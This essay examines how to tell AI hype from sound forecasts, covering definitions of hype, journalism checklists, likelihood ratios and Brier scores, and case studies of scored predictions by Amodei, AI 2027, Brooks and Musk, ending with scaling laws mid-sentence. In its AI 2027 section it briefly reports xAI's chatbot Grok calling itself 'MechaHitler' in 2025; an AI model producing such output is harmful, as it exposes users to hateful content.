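# Criteria for telling AI hype from accurate anticipation of progress

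## What is AI hype, and how can a marker of it be tested?

AI hype commonly refers to claims about artificial intelligence that go further than the evidence for them. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a report chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, traces cycles of inflated expectation back to the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name. It connects these cycles with the "AI winters", periods when funding dried up for the whole field or for branches of it such as neural networks. Earlier hype mostly stayed inside conferences and scientific magazines, but the present round reaches the general public, most of whom have no tools for judging what they hear.

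People whose money, policies or careers depend on AI progress usually have to judge predictions about it before anyone knows the outcome. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) plays a recording of Elon Musk, who thinks that AI smarter than any human might exist "by the end of this year", and by the end of the following year at the latest. The usual advice is to look for markers, which are features of a claim or its source that a reader can check in advance and that supposedly separate hype from sound forecasts. A precise date might be one marker, and a financial interest in being believed another. Whether a marker works is an empirical question, and answering it requires a definition of hype and a way of counting cases of it.

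### Definitions

The strictest definition comes from Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, a paper about hype among researchers. Thais counts as hype any performance claim, capability narrative or system description that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means reproducible, properly designed research whose result holds outside the original experiment and is described in exact words. For example, a researcher whose model scores well on MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of multiple-choice questions, can report a high score on those questions, but reporting "language understanding" would be hype by this standard. Theoretical support means a provable derivation from statistics or mathematics.

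This standard is too strict for forecasts. Nobody can run a reproducible experiment on next year's system, and almost no prediction about technology follows from a theorem, so almost every forecast would count as hype, even careful ones.

Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, understands hype as misrepresenting and exaggerating what AI systems can do and how well they do it. She traces much of it to anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human qualities to things that are not human. She discusses a study in which health professionals compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions. They rated about 45% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, against less than 5% of the physicians'. Placani objects to concluding from these ratings, which she does not dispute, that the chatbot has empathy, a capacity to recognise and share what others feel.

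Thais judges hype by comparing a claim with the evidence for it, while Placani compares the claim with the system's actual capabilities. Someone who announces a capability without evidence and turns out to be right has therefore produced hype by Thais's definition but a true statement by Placani's. *AI Perception vs. Reality* sides with Placani, holding that "the essence of hype is that it is beyond reality". This describes hype fairly in hindsight but is not much help in advance, because on this definition only the outcome can show whether a claim was hype. The chapter concedes that this judgment often falls to future historians.

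Kotliar (2025), in *Can't stop the hype*, aims more to study hype than to debunk it. He offers a typology of five types of AI hype, under the acronym STATE, and six heuristics for identifying and exploring it. He wants researchers to use both in fieldwork on what really happens in the "revolutions" that AI is said to bring. E-International Relations credits him with treating hype as hyperbolic discourse, and adds that hyperbole can be pessimistic as well as optimistic. Of the four hypes it finds in government thinking about AI, two promise better lives and economic growth, and two predict social decay and human extinction. If exaggeration is what matters, predictions of doom and announcements that a technology is finished need the same scrutiny as sales pitches.

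Other scholars look beyond single claims. Hendrix's guests, who work in a young field they call hype studies, see hype as something that executives, journalists and audiences produce together. They also see it as a matter of power, since few people can make their vision of the future heard. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reserves "deep hype" for promises too distant for anyone to check now. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that hype is the wrong target altogether.

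The most workable definition for judging a claim in advance keeps Thais's comparison with evidence but drops the demand for proof. Hype then means stating a claim about a technology more strongly than the evidence supports, usually in a way that promotes the technology. Under this definition, hype is a matter of degree, and whether a claim is hype is a separate question from whether it is false.

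### Lies, mistakes and enthusiasm

Some AI promotion is deliberate deception. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet to get better numbers for its marketing. Most hype doesn't require deliberate deception. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, lets the audience hear the everyday sense, and can fall back on the technical one if someone objects. They cite the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, a technique that gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The text leaves open whether the model is "actually" reasoning, but the title describes the technique as one that "elicits reasoning". No sentence in the paper has to be a lie, and LaCroix and colleagues stress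 that the effect does not depend on a conscious wish to deceive.

Hype differs from honest error in how far the claim goes beyond the evidence. Thais describes how a disease-prediction tool that works on one hospital's images may fail on another's. If the developers report only that it worked at the first hospital, they are right. If they test it carefully at five hospitals, say so, and it then fails at a sixth, they have made an honest mistake. If they test it at one hospital and advertise it as a tool that diagnoses disease, that is hype, even if they believe the claim.

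Enthusiasm is a state of mind that is common around new technology. *Technological hype and AI in journalism* attributes it to a bias towards novelty, bandwagon effects and the mental shortcuts people take when uncertain. An enthusiast who thinks a bold outcome has a one-in-five chance, and says so, is not hyping it.

A claim's usefulness to the person making it therefore does not settle whether it is true. DeepMind's researchers called their game-playing system AlphaZero "superhuman", a word Thais lists among the magical and superhuman language that feeds hype. The word was good publicity, but it was also correct about playing strength, since AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a chess program that already outplayed every human. Claims about self-driving cars have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Musk called the problem almost solved in 2015, and in 2017 Jensen Huang, the head of the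 chip maker Nvidia, said the industry could realise the vision "right now". Both had something to sell and were wrong about the timing. Thais, an academic with no product to sell, wrote in 2024 that companies had tested only a handful of prototypes on public roads and that safe, reliable autonomous vehicles lay beyond the immediate horizon, but Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020.

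### The published checklists

Several authors have turned their suspicion of hype into lists that a reader can apply. Among the best known are the questions of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, which Marcus, in *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, adapted from their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. They would have a reader ask:

1. What did the system actually do, once the rhetoric is gone?
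2. How general is the result?
3. Is there a demo that accepts the reader's own examples?
4. If the system is "better than humans", which humans, and by how much?
5. How far does success at this task go towards genuine AI?
6. How robust is the system when the data or the conditions change?

Their main example is a 2018 Microsoft press release about software that could supposedly answer questions about a document as well as a person. *Newsweek* turned this into a story about robots that could read better than humans and put millions of jobs at risk. In the test behind the claim, every answer appeared word for word in the text. Given a story in which Alexander points out a cat and Chloe goes to pet it, the system could find who went for a walk, but it could not work out whether Chloe had seen the cat, which the reader has to infer.

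Later lists pay more attention to language and to who is speaking. AIhub's *How to spot AI hype* (2021) warns about emotive wording, anthropomorphism (a headline about a "depressed" security robot), the speaker's motives, and stories that confirm what the reader already believes. Kapoor and Narayanan's *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022) sorts the pitfalls into four groups: flawed comparisons between AI and people; hyperbolic, incorrect or unfalsifiable claims; uncritical use of self-interested sources; and failure to discuss limitations. Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* summarises a later guide, by Kapoor and two journalists, that advises reporters to question the data and not to fall for hype. Coyne's *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (2026) is meant for public bodies about to spend money. According to the accompanying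 checklist from the University of Michigan's Ford School, a buyer should establish what the company claims, how convincing its evidence is, and how satisfied similar clients were.

The lists overlap a good deal. Nearly all of them call for evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word, whether from a demo, a study or another customer. Marcus and Davis, AIhub, and Kapoor and Narayanan all include inflated comparisons with humans. Every list after Marcus and Davis's six questions also gives separate weight to the claimant's interest, which the six questions touch on only in a dig at "press people".

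Most of the items on these lists concern claims about what a system can do now, or how a journalist wrote the story. Only a few concern forecasts, and the items seem rarely to have been tested against outcomes. In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan drew up their list from more than 50 stories in five publications. They looked for ways articles mislead, and did not count how often the articles' claims later came true. Their lead example is a 2019 *New York Times* feature on Bakpax, a product for grading schoolwork automatically, in which they found 19 problems. Bakpax shut down in May 2022. That is suggestive, but one failed product cannot show that the pitfalls predict failure. Showing that would also require counting the problems in articles about products that survived.

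By contrast, another item on the same list flagged a forecast that soon proved at least partly right. Under "unjustified claims about future progress", Kapoor and Narayanan quoted a prediction in a *New York Times* article that chatbots, though clumsy today, "will eventually become truly conversational". They published the checklist on 30 September 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The same sentence in the article also predicted that chatbots would develop their own personalities, which is harder to score. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the forecast came without evidence, and they may well have been right about that. But a reader who took the flag as a reason to expect clumsy chatbots for years would have been badly wrong.

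Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, come closer to measuring a marker. They analysed AI coverage in three prominent American dailies and found it cautious overall, but more positive in tone where only developers or vendors spoke about their own tools. Stories with only interested sources therefore differ in tone, but a positive story may still be accurate.

In a survey that accompanies *AI Perception vs. Reality*, most of the researchers who answered the relevant part favoured a public repository of predictions about AI, with regular checks on their accuracy. Only about a third of those surveyed chose to answer that part, so the result reflects the views of people who already worry about hype more than those of the profession as a whole.

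### Testing a marker against outcomes

A repository of that kind would make the test fairly simple. The tester gathers old claims of one type, including forgotten ones, because a collection of famous blunders would make any marker they share look like a sign of failure. The tester then sets resolution criteria, the rules for judging each claim right or wrong. Someone who does not know the outcomes notes which claims carry the marker. The last step is to count how many claims with the marker, and how many without it, turned out to be right.

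Testing a marker starts with the base rate, the share of claims of this kind that come true. In an invented example, 40 out of 100 claims came true, and the marker, say a named independent test, appeared in 60% of the claims that came true and 30% of those that failed.

| Invented figures | Came true | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Marker absent | 16 | 42 | 58 |
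| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 42 claims with the marker, 24 (about 57%) came true, compared with 16 of the 58 without it (about 28%). Overall, 40% came true, so a reader should give a claim a 40% chance before checking for the marker, then about 57% if it has the marker or 28% if it doesn't.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the marker. It is the marker's frequency among claims that came true divided by its frequency among claims that failed, which here is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. Multiplying the base-rate odds by this ratio gives the odds that a claim with the marker will come true. A base rate of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, and doubling them gives 4 to 3, or 4 out of 7, which is the same 57%. Warning signs have ratios below 1. A marker with a ratio of 1 carries no information, even if it sounds sensible.

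Some popular markers may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Placani finds anthropomorphic language so widespread in AI, starting with the name of the field, that it seems inescapable. If nearly everyone writes that systems "learn" and "recognise", true claims will contain such words about as often as false ones. The words may still mislead people about how the systems work, which is Placani's concern, but they would not help anyone identify the claims that fail.

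The base rate can matter more than the marker. If a type of claim comes true only 10% of the time, passing a check with the same likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability from 10% to about 18%. The claim will still most likely fail. People can disagree about a claim's type, though. A promise about self-driving cars might belong with promises about cars, about AI, or about products whose maker needs investors, and each group could have a different base rate.

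Small samples are another problem. If a marker appears in two of five true claims and one of five failed ones, its likelihood ratio is 2. If the tester then decides that one of those two true claims lacks the marker, the ratio drops to 1.

Two more measures apply to forecasts that come with a probability. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely occur. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 (0.1 squared) if the event happens and 0.81 (0.9 squared) if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Because the difference is squared, confident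 mistakes raise the score sharply, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of no use for telling one claim from another. In the invented example, this would be true of a forecaster who answered "40%" to every claim, and their Brier score would be 0.24. A forecaster who answered 57% when the marker was present and 28% when it was absent would also be calibrated, and would score about 0.22. That is a real but small improvement, from a marker that appears twice as often in true claims as in failed ones.

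### Two ways of being wrong

A reader can err by believing a claim that then fails (credulity) or by dismissing one that then comes true (wrongful dismissal). Writing on hype is mostly about credulity, and examples of the harm it does are easy to find. *AI Perception vs. Reality* mentions social scientists who worked on the problem of displaced truck drivers because of wildly optimistic predictions about self-driving trucks. Wrongful dismissal gets less attention, though CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* grants that sceptics have raised well-founded concerns and warns that some of them may underestimate current progress. Bachman's *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype* describes how wrongful dismissal can happen when a critic attacks a caricature of a claim instead of examining the claim someone actually made.

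A test of a marker should give equal weight to the two possible errors, believing a false claim and dismissing a true one, because the tester cannot know who will use the marker. People who have to act on a claim should weigh each error by the harm it would do them, which is seldom the same for both. If believing a false claim would do harm C and dismissing a true one would do harm D, acting on the claim is the better choice when the probability that it is true is higher than C / (C + D).

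An early investor can lose only the stake, but might miss a gain many times larger. With a stake of 1 and a forgone gain of 9 (invented figures again), the threshold is 10%, and the claim at 57% is far above it. For a regulator deciding whether to let hospitals rely on a diagnostic tool, approving one that does not work might do four times the harm of holding back one that does. The threshold would then be 80%, and the same claim falls well short. Both can accept the 57% and be right to act differently. The regulator's threshold also depends on what the claim is about. When someone warns that a system is dangerous, precautions may be a small burden compared with the harm they could prevent, so even an improbable warning can deserve a response.

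For most newspaper readers, neither error does much harm beyond some needless worry or an unpleasant surprise a few years later. They have no decision to make by Friday, so they can leave the claim's probability at 57%. A student who chooses a profession partly because of such claims is closer to the investor, but has only one career and cannot spread the risk.

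## Can the claim be proved false, and by what date?

A claim can be counted as a success or failure only if people can agree afterwards which it was. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of technology forecasts, *My Dated Predictions* (2018), and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, according to his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), and he now calls even 2027 "probably wildly optimistic". Some readers took offence at his pessimism, but people who disagree with him about electric cars can still agree that he was right about the date.

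### The parts of a checkable claim

A claim that a stranger could score has five parts:

1. an event, described so that believers and doubters would recognise the same thing;
2. a threshold, which settles how much of it is enough;
3. a date by which it must have happened;
4. a judge, meaning a person, an institution or a published figure that decides;
5. a probability.

A forecast's resolution criteria are its event, threshold, date and judge. Brooks's car forecast has nearly all of them, since he also links to the sales report he follows. He gave no probability, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score, and a miss would not have shown how wrong he was.

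If a claim names no judge, the claimant usually decides whether it came true, and the claimant has the most reason to be lenient. The wording also has to be on record before the outcome. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalled that in about 2019 he and his colleagues had expected language models to earn billions of dollars and help people program within five years. Perhaps they had, but an audience that first hears a prediction after it has come true can't score it or know how many others the same people made.

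### How claims escape a verdict

Using the word "could" is the easiest way to keep a claim from being proved false. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves quotes OpenAI's statement that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "could help us elevate humanity". That statement will still be true if humanity is never elevated. "Could" covers a 2% chance as well as a 95% chance, and a speaker who has a probability in mind can state it.

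Putting a number in a forecast of AGI does not make the term itself any clearer. People usually mean a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, but Belsunces Gonçalves reports that most papers on the subject never define "general purpose", and that researchers disagree about how much generality they want. Some think today's language models already are AGI, while others think the methods behind them can never produce it. While they disagree, no event can settle a forecast of AGI to everyone's satisfaction. He also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once it generated at least $100 billion in profits. That criterion can be checked, but it measures commercial success more than intelligence.

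Belsunces Gonçalves thinks vagueness helps a technology's promoters. Investors with different hopes can all back a technology with no fixed use, and if it fails, its promoters can rename it or find it another purpose. A narrowly defined product, such as insulin, is hard to revive after a failure.

Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that promoters of AGI keep attention on an "ever-receding technological horizon", but the dates he collects do not quite show this. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence, which means 2030 if "a few" is two and 2038 if it is five. Amodei wrote a month later that powerful AI might come as early as 2026, or much later. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. These people were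 predicting different things, and none of the dates had passed when Belsunces Gonçalves wrote. To show that the horizon is receding, a critic would have to find one person repeatedly postponing the same event as its date approaches, and that requires a fixed definition of the event, which is missing here.

A prediction can also avoid being proved false by using a word with more than one meaning. LaCroix and colleagues distinguish innocent polysemy, in which a word simply has several related senses, from strategic polysemy, in which a speaker benefits from those multiple senses. "Agent" is one of their examples. In technical usage it can mean little more than a program that maps inputs to outputs, often in a loop, while in everyday usage it means someone who acts on their own initiative. In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce. One company running one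 such program would make this true in the technical sense, but many of his listeners probably imagined something closer to a colleague. Resolution criteria would have required him to specify which meaning he intended.

Vague language can also come from honest uncertainty. LaCroix and colleagues grant that a young science normally starts with inexact everyday terms and sharpens them later. They object to people who keep using such a term in public when they can foresee that it will mislead. Brooks, who is no promoter of AI, expected in 2018 that something new and important would emerge in the field but could not know what. He therefore predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks, would arrive between 2023 and 2027. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he counts large language models as that thing, while admitting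 that he had no idea it would be them and was lucky with the date. Yet he also explains there that language models are built out of deep networks, so the wording of his prediction seems to exclude them.

Forecasters who doubt whether or when something will happen can state a probability instead of using vague words. Doubt about what the thing will be is harder to express, but a listener can at least ask what would count as failure. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he had "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence" that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. Matching a Nobel Prize winner is a poor threshold, but he also described an outcome that would prove him wrong, in which the technology stalls within months and people laugh at him for the next ten years.

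### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made a much more checkable forecast the same evening, 10 March 2025, when asked about jobs. He thought that in three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all" of it. He gave no probability for either.

The three to six months ended between 10 June and 10 September 2025. The twelve months ended on 10 March 2026, but his "and then" could mean he was counting from the 90% milestone, which would move that deadline up to six months later. So the forecast has an event, a threshold and a fairly good date, but he didn't say whose code he meant or which code counts. Programmers throw away much of what they and their tools write, and companies often count only merged code, the code they accept into the shared version of a program.

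Two company figures help test the claim, although both date from after the deadline. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026. The two companies may count AI-generated code differently.

| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | Evidence | Likely verdict for September 2025 |
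|---|---|---|
| Lines written, at one firm | Amodei's word that it happened at Anthropic | Possibly true, but he gives no date |
| Code merged, at one firm | Anthropic's "over 80%", eight months late | Probably false |
| Lines written, at all firms | No worldwide count | Probably false |
| Code merged, at all firms | Google's 75%, seven months late | Almost certainly false |

Amodei favours the most generous reading. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that his prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many users of its models. He remembered having said "90% of the lines of code", but the 2025 sentence does not include the word "lines". He also remembered making the remark eight or nine months earlier, but it was about eleven months old, so anyone counting from his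 date would give him two or three extra months. This need not be dishonest, since people misremember what they said a year ago, but it is a good reason to write the criteria down.

A version that a stranger could have scored might run:

> By 10 September 2025, AI models will have written at least 90% of the lines of code merged during the previous month at Anthropic, at Google and at Microsoft. A line counts if a model generated it and nobody changed it before the merge. An auditor whom all three companies accept in advance will count the lines, and the claim is void if any of them refuses. The probability that the claim is true is 60%.

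The 60% and the choice of companies are both invented. This version of the forecast very probably failed, since Google was still at 75% seven months after the deadline. A version for Anthropic alone would have come closer to being right.

Someone who dismissed the forecast in March 2025 and expected little to change would have been more wrong than Amodei, at least about his own company. Anthropic says that before February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. Fifteen months later, the share was over 80%. Amodei missed his deadline on most readings of the forecast, but a delay of some months would hardly have mattered to someone deciding whether to learn to work with these tools.

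Even if the prediction were scored perfectly, most people might not learn what they wanted to know from the result. Patel objected that compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software in one sense. Amodei agreed and called his own measure a "very weak criterion". He then described a spectrum that starts with models writing 90% of code and then all of it, moves on to models doing 90% and then all of today's software engineering tasks, and ends with 90% less demand for engineers. He complained that people had mistaken the start of this spectrum for the end. The 2025 transcript supports him on that, because straight after the famous sentence he added that a human programmer would still have to decide what the program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

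### AI 2027 marks its own work

In April 2025 a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI develops from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group included numbers in the story so that it could check them later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it assessed its predictions for the first year.

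AI 2027's numerical predictions are graded with a "pace of progress" multiplier, which compares how fast each quantity moved in reality with how fast it moved in the story. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the prediction, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems for models to fix, the starting score was 72%, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, for a multiplier of about 0.2. The best score at the end of the year was 81%, still below the mid-2025 prediction.

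Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached the predicted $500 billion in October instead of June. Across all the numerical predictions, the authors estimate that progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the story.

The multiplier also produces new dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors give the same range but prefer mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

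The 65% depends on how one averages. The authors first average within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then across the categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The difference comes largely from computing power, which accounts for seven of the fifteen predictions and was mostly on schedule. If all seven had a multiplier of exactly 1, the other eight would have to average only about 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. The authors' method gives those eight more weight, which makes sense for a reader who cares what AI systems can do. It also gives the authors the lower score, so they did not choose it to flatter themselves.

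Some of their other decisions have a larger effect, such as which curve to compare progress against. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At an 80% success rate, time horizons for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 forecasting model. But the graph they originally shared contained an error and showed a different curve, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace of that one. The higher figure is the better test of what the model implied, but the lower one is the relevant figure for anyone who took the graph at face value in April 2025.

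The authors found most of the story's qualitative predictions on pace, but the criteria for judging these are looser. The story predicted that models in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as some from 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote to the story had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompt, but Grok's behaviour was only partly prompted, and the authors leave open whether the prediction failed. They also concede that one long passage was already true when they published it. One reader objected that they never defined how "frequently" companies would update their models, and also noticed that they now put the leading company zero to two months ahead of its rivals without saying which company leads.

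A multiplier treats every missed prediction as a delay. This makes it useful for the forecasters' main question, how fast AI is moving compared with their scenario, but poor for judging whether a particular claim was right. Anyone who had bet on a score of 85% by mid-2025 would have lost the whole stake, however fast scores rose afterwards.

### What counts as driverless

Brooks also grades his own predictions, but they are easy to check because he leaves the original wording unchanged. The taxi predictions in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020) read the same as those in the 2026 edition. In one of them, he predicts that no major American city will have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations", even in a restricted area, before 2032. He commented in 2018 that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this.

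At the start of 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not accept that his prediction had failed. In his view the cars are not driverless, because Waymo staff can look through a car's cameras and tell it what to do when it gets stuck. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much the cars can depend on these staff. Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. They can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human to confirm. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked junctions.

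Nothing in the 2018 table rules out remote help. Brooks maintains that it was "implicit" at the time that a "self driving" car needed no further human control. Engineers may well have used the term that way, but most other people in 2018 would surely have called a taxi with nobody at the wheel driverless.

Brooks has a better argument, which depends little on the remote staff. His original prediction specified "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and found that the service chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house. If that is typical, the prediction has not yet failed as originally worded.

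In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" to his scorecard, for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what everyone had promised. In the July 2026 revision he gives Waymo as his first example and says that in such cases he does "want to claim accuracy". He also relaxes his definition for a different prediction, that fifty of the hundred biggest American cities will not have driverless taxis before 2028, by counting services with remote operators. This makes the prediction easier to refute, but it still looks safe, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities at the end of 2026 to fifty by the end of 2027. He has not relaxed the definition for the 2032 prediction, where only the word "arbitrary" would then keep the prediction from being refuted.

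Most of Brooks's entries are also hard to get wrong because they only give the earliest date something could happen. "No earlier than 2032" is wrong only if the event comes before 2032, and it is still correct if the event comes in 2070 or never. Brooks now considers his dates for people on Mars far too optimistic, yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong". A sound "no earlier than" date is useful to someone deciding whether to believe a salesman, but it doesn't help anyone work out when the event will happen. A high score on such entries is therefore less impressive than a high score on predictions that would be wrong if the event came either too early or too late.

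### A million robotaxis

Elon Musk's promises about self-driving Teslas have been specific enough to prove false. In early 2019, as Brooks recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023), Musk promised a million robotaxis on the road by 2020, but there were still none at the start of 2023.

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said that the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, but by November he was promising only to double it, to about 60. He also wanted the service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025. On 1 January 2026 Brooks reported that it was running in none of them. Brooks is not neutral, since he has predicted that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will matter in this market, but a false report about which cities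 have a taxi service would be easy to expose.

Musk was not the only one. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen have now passed their dates, and by his count none has come true, even late. He chose the predictions himself and applies his strict idea of driverless, so another judge might let one or two through. Even so, these are claims with a year attached, from people who knew the industry, and the year did not make them reliable. What the dates did was allow Brooks to draw up the chart. (How much a bad record should count against the next promise is a separate question.)

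### Why detail makes a claim less likely

A detailed forecast sounds well informed. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested the effect of detail on professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a break in relations after an invasion of Poland cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

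They broke the rule that adding a condition to a claim can never raise its probability. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given that A has happened. The second number cannot be more than 1, so the product cannot be more than the probability of A alone.

Suppose, very generously, that each of Musk's six cities had an 80% chance of getting the service by the end of 2025. If the six outcomes were independent, the chance of all six would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. If they all succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%. The outcomes were linked, because the same software had to work everywhere and what delays one city probably delays the rest. The true figure for a promise like this lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much the parts have in common. The rewritten version of Amodei's forecast is likewise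 harder to fulfil because it names three companies. If Anthropic alone had a 60% chance, the chance for all three could be no higher than 60%.

Sceptics can abuse the same arithmetic. They can make almost anything look impossible, including things that have already happened, by dividing it into enough steps and giving each an 80% chance. Brooks comes close to this with humanoid robots. He lists a "conjunction" of twelve things that a person must accept to believe chief executives' promises of robots in homes within a few years. Ten of the twelve describe present robots or demonstrations of them, for instance that their batteries last minutes and that they cannot get up after a fall. These are good reasons for doubt, but one advance might remove several of them, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would understate the robots' chances. One executive's forecast that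 humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030 looks weak even without that calculation.

Detail makes a claim easier to score, but it also tends to make the claim less likely to be true. "AI will change programming" is close to certain and almost worthless as a forecast. "AI will write 90% of the code merged at three named companies by 10 September" was probably false, but people could have learned a good deal from it.

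Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for checkability in the usual way, because a claim that nobody can check is never found to be true or false. A date and a threshold show that a claim can be scored, but a reader has to look at the evidence behind it to decide how likely it is.

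## How is a measured trend turned into a forecast?

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. It suits AI better than many fields because several important quantities in AI have changed smoothly for years. A full forecast links three curves. The first relates the computing power used to train a model to its errors in training, the second relates those errors to a benchmark score, and the third relates the score to a date. The first curve is the most dependable, but people who quote these forecasts mostly care about scores and dates.

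### From computing power to training loss

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a text (strictly the next token, which is a word or part of one). The loss measures how badly it does this. The less probability the model gives to the word that really comes next, the higher the loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the compute, data or parameters that went into training. For compute, it often has this form:

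L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. L0 is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict every word a person will write next. The rest of the loss, a·C^(−b), is reducible. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate L0, a and b by training small models and fitting the curve to their losses.

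With b = 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. With invented figures of 1.70 for L0 and 0.50 for the reducible loss, the total loss would fall from 2.20 to about 2.15. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Steady progress under such a law therefore requires exponential growth in compute, which the formula does not guarantee.

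The exponent b comes from a more detailed formula, which *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also uses. The formula adds two terms to the irreducible loss, one that shrinks as the model gets more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and one that shrinks as it gets more data. Compute is proportional to parameters times data. If the two terms have exponents i and k, and the developer splits the compute budget between parameters and data to minimize loss, b equals i·k / (i + k). For example, if both exponents are 0.1, b is 0.05.

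Mistakes in these exponents can be expensive. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from smooth curves that parameters should grow much faster than data, and as a result developers trained early language models on too little text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, also working from smooth curves, found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

A well-known successful use of a scaling law is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to the company's 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted a law of this form to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main training run started, without using any partial results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. This was a real forecast, but outsiders cannot verify it because OpenAI did not publish the compute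 figures.

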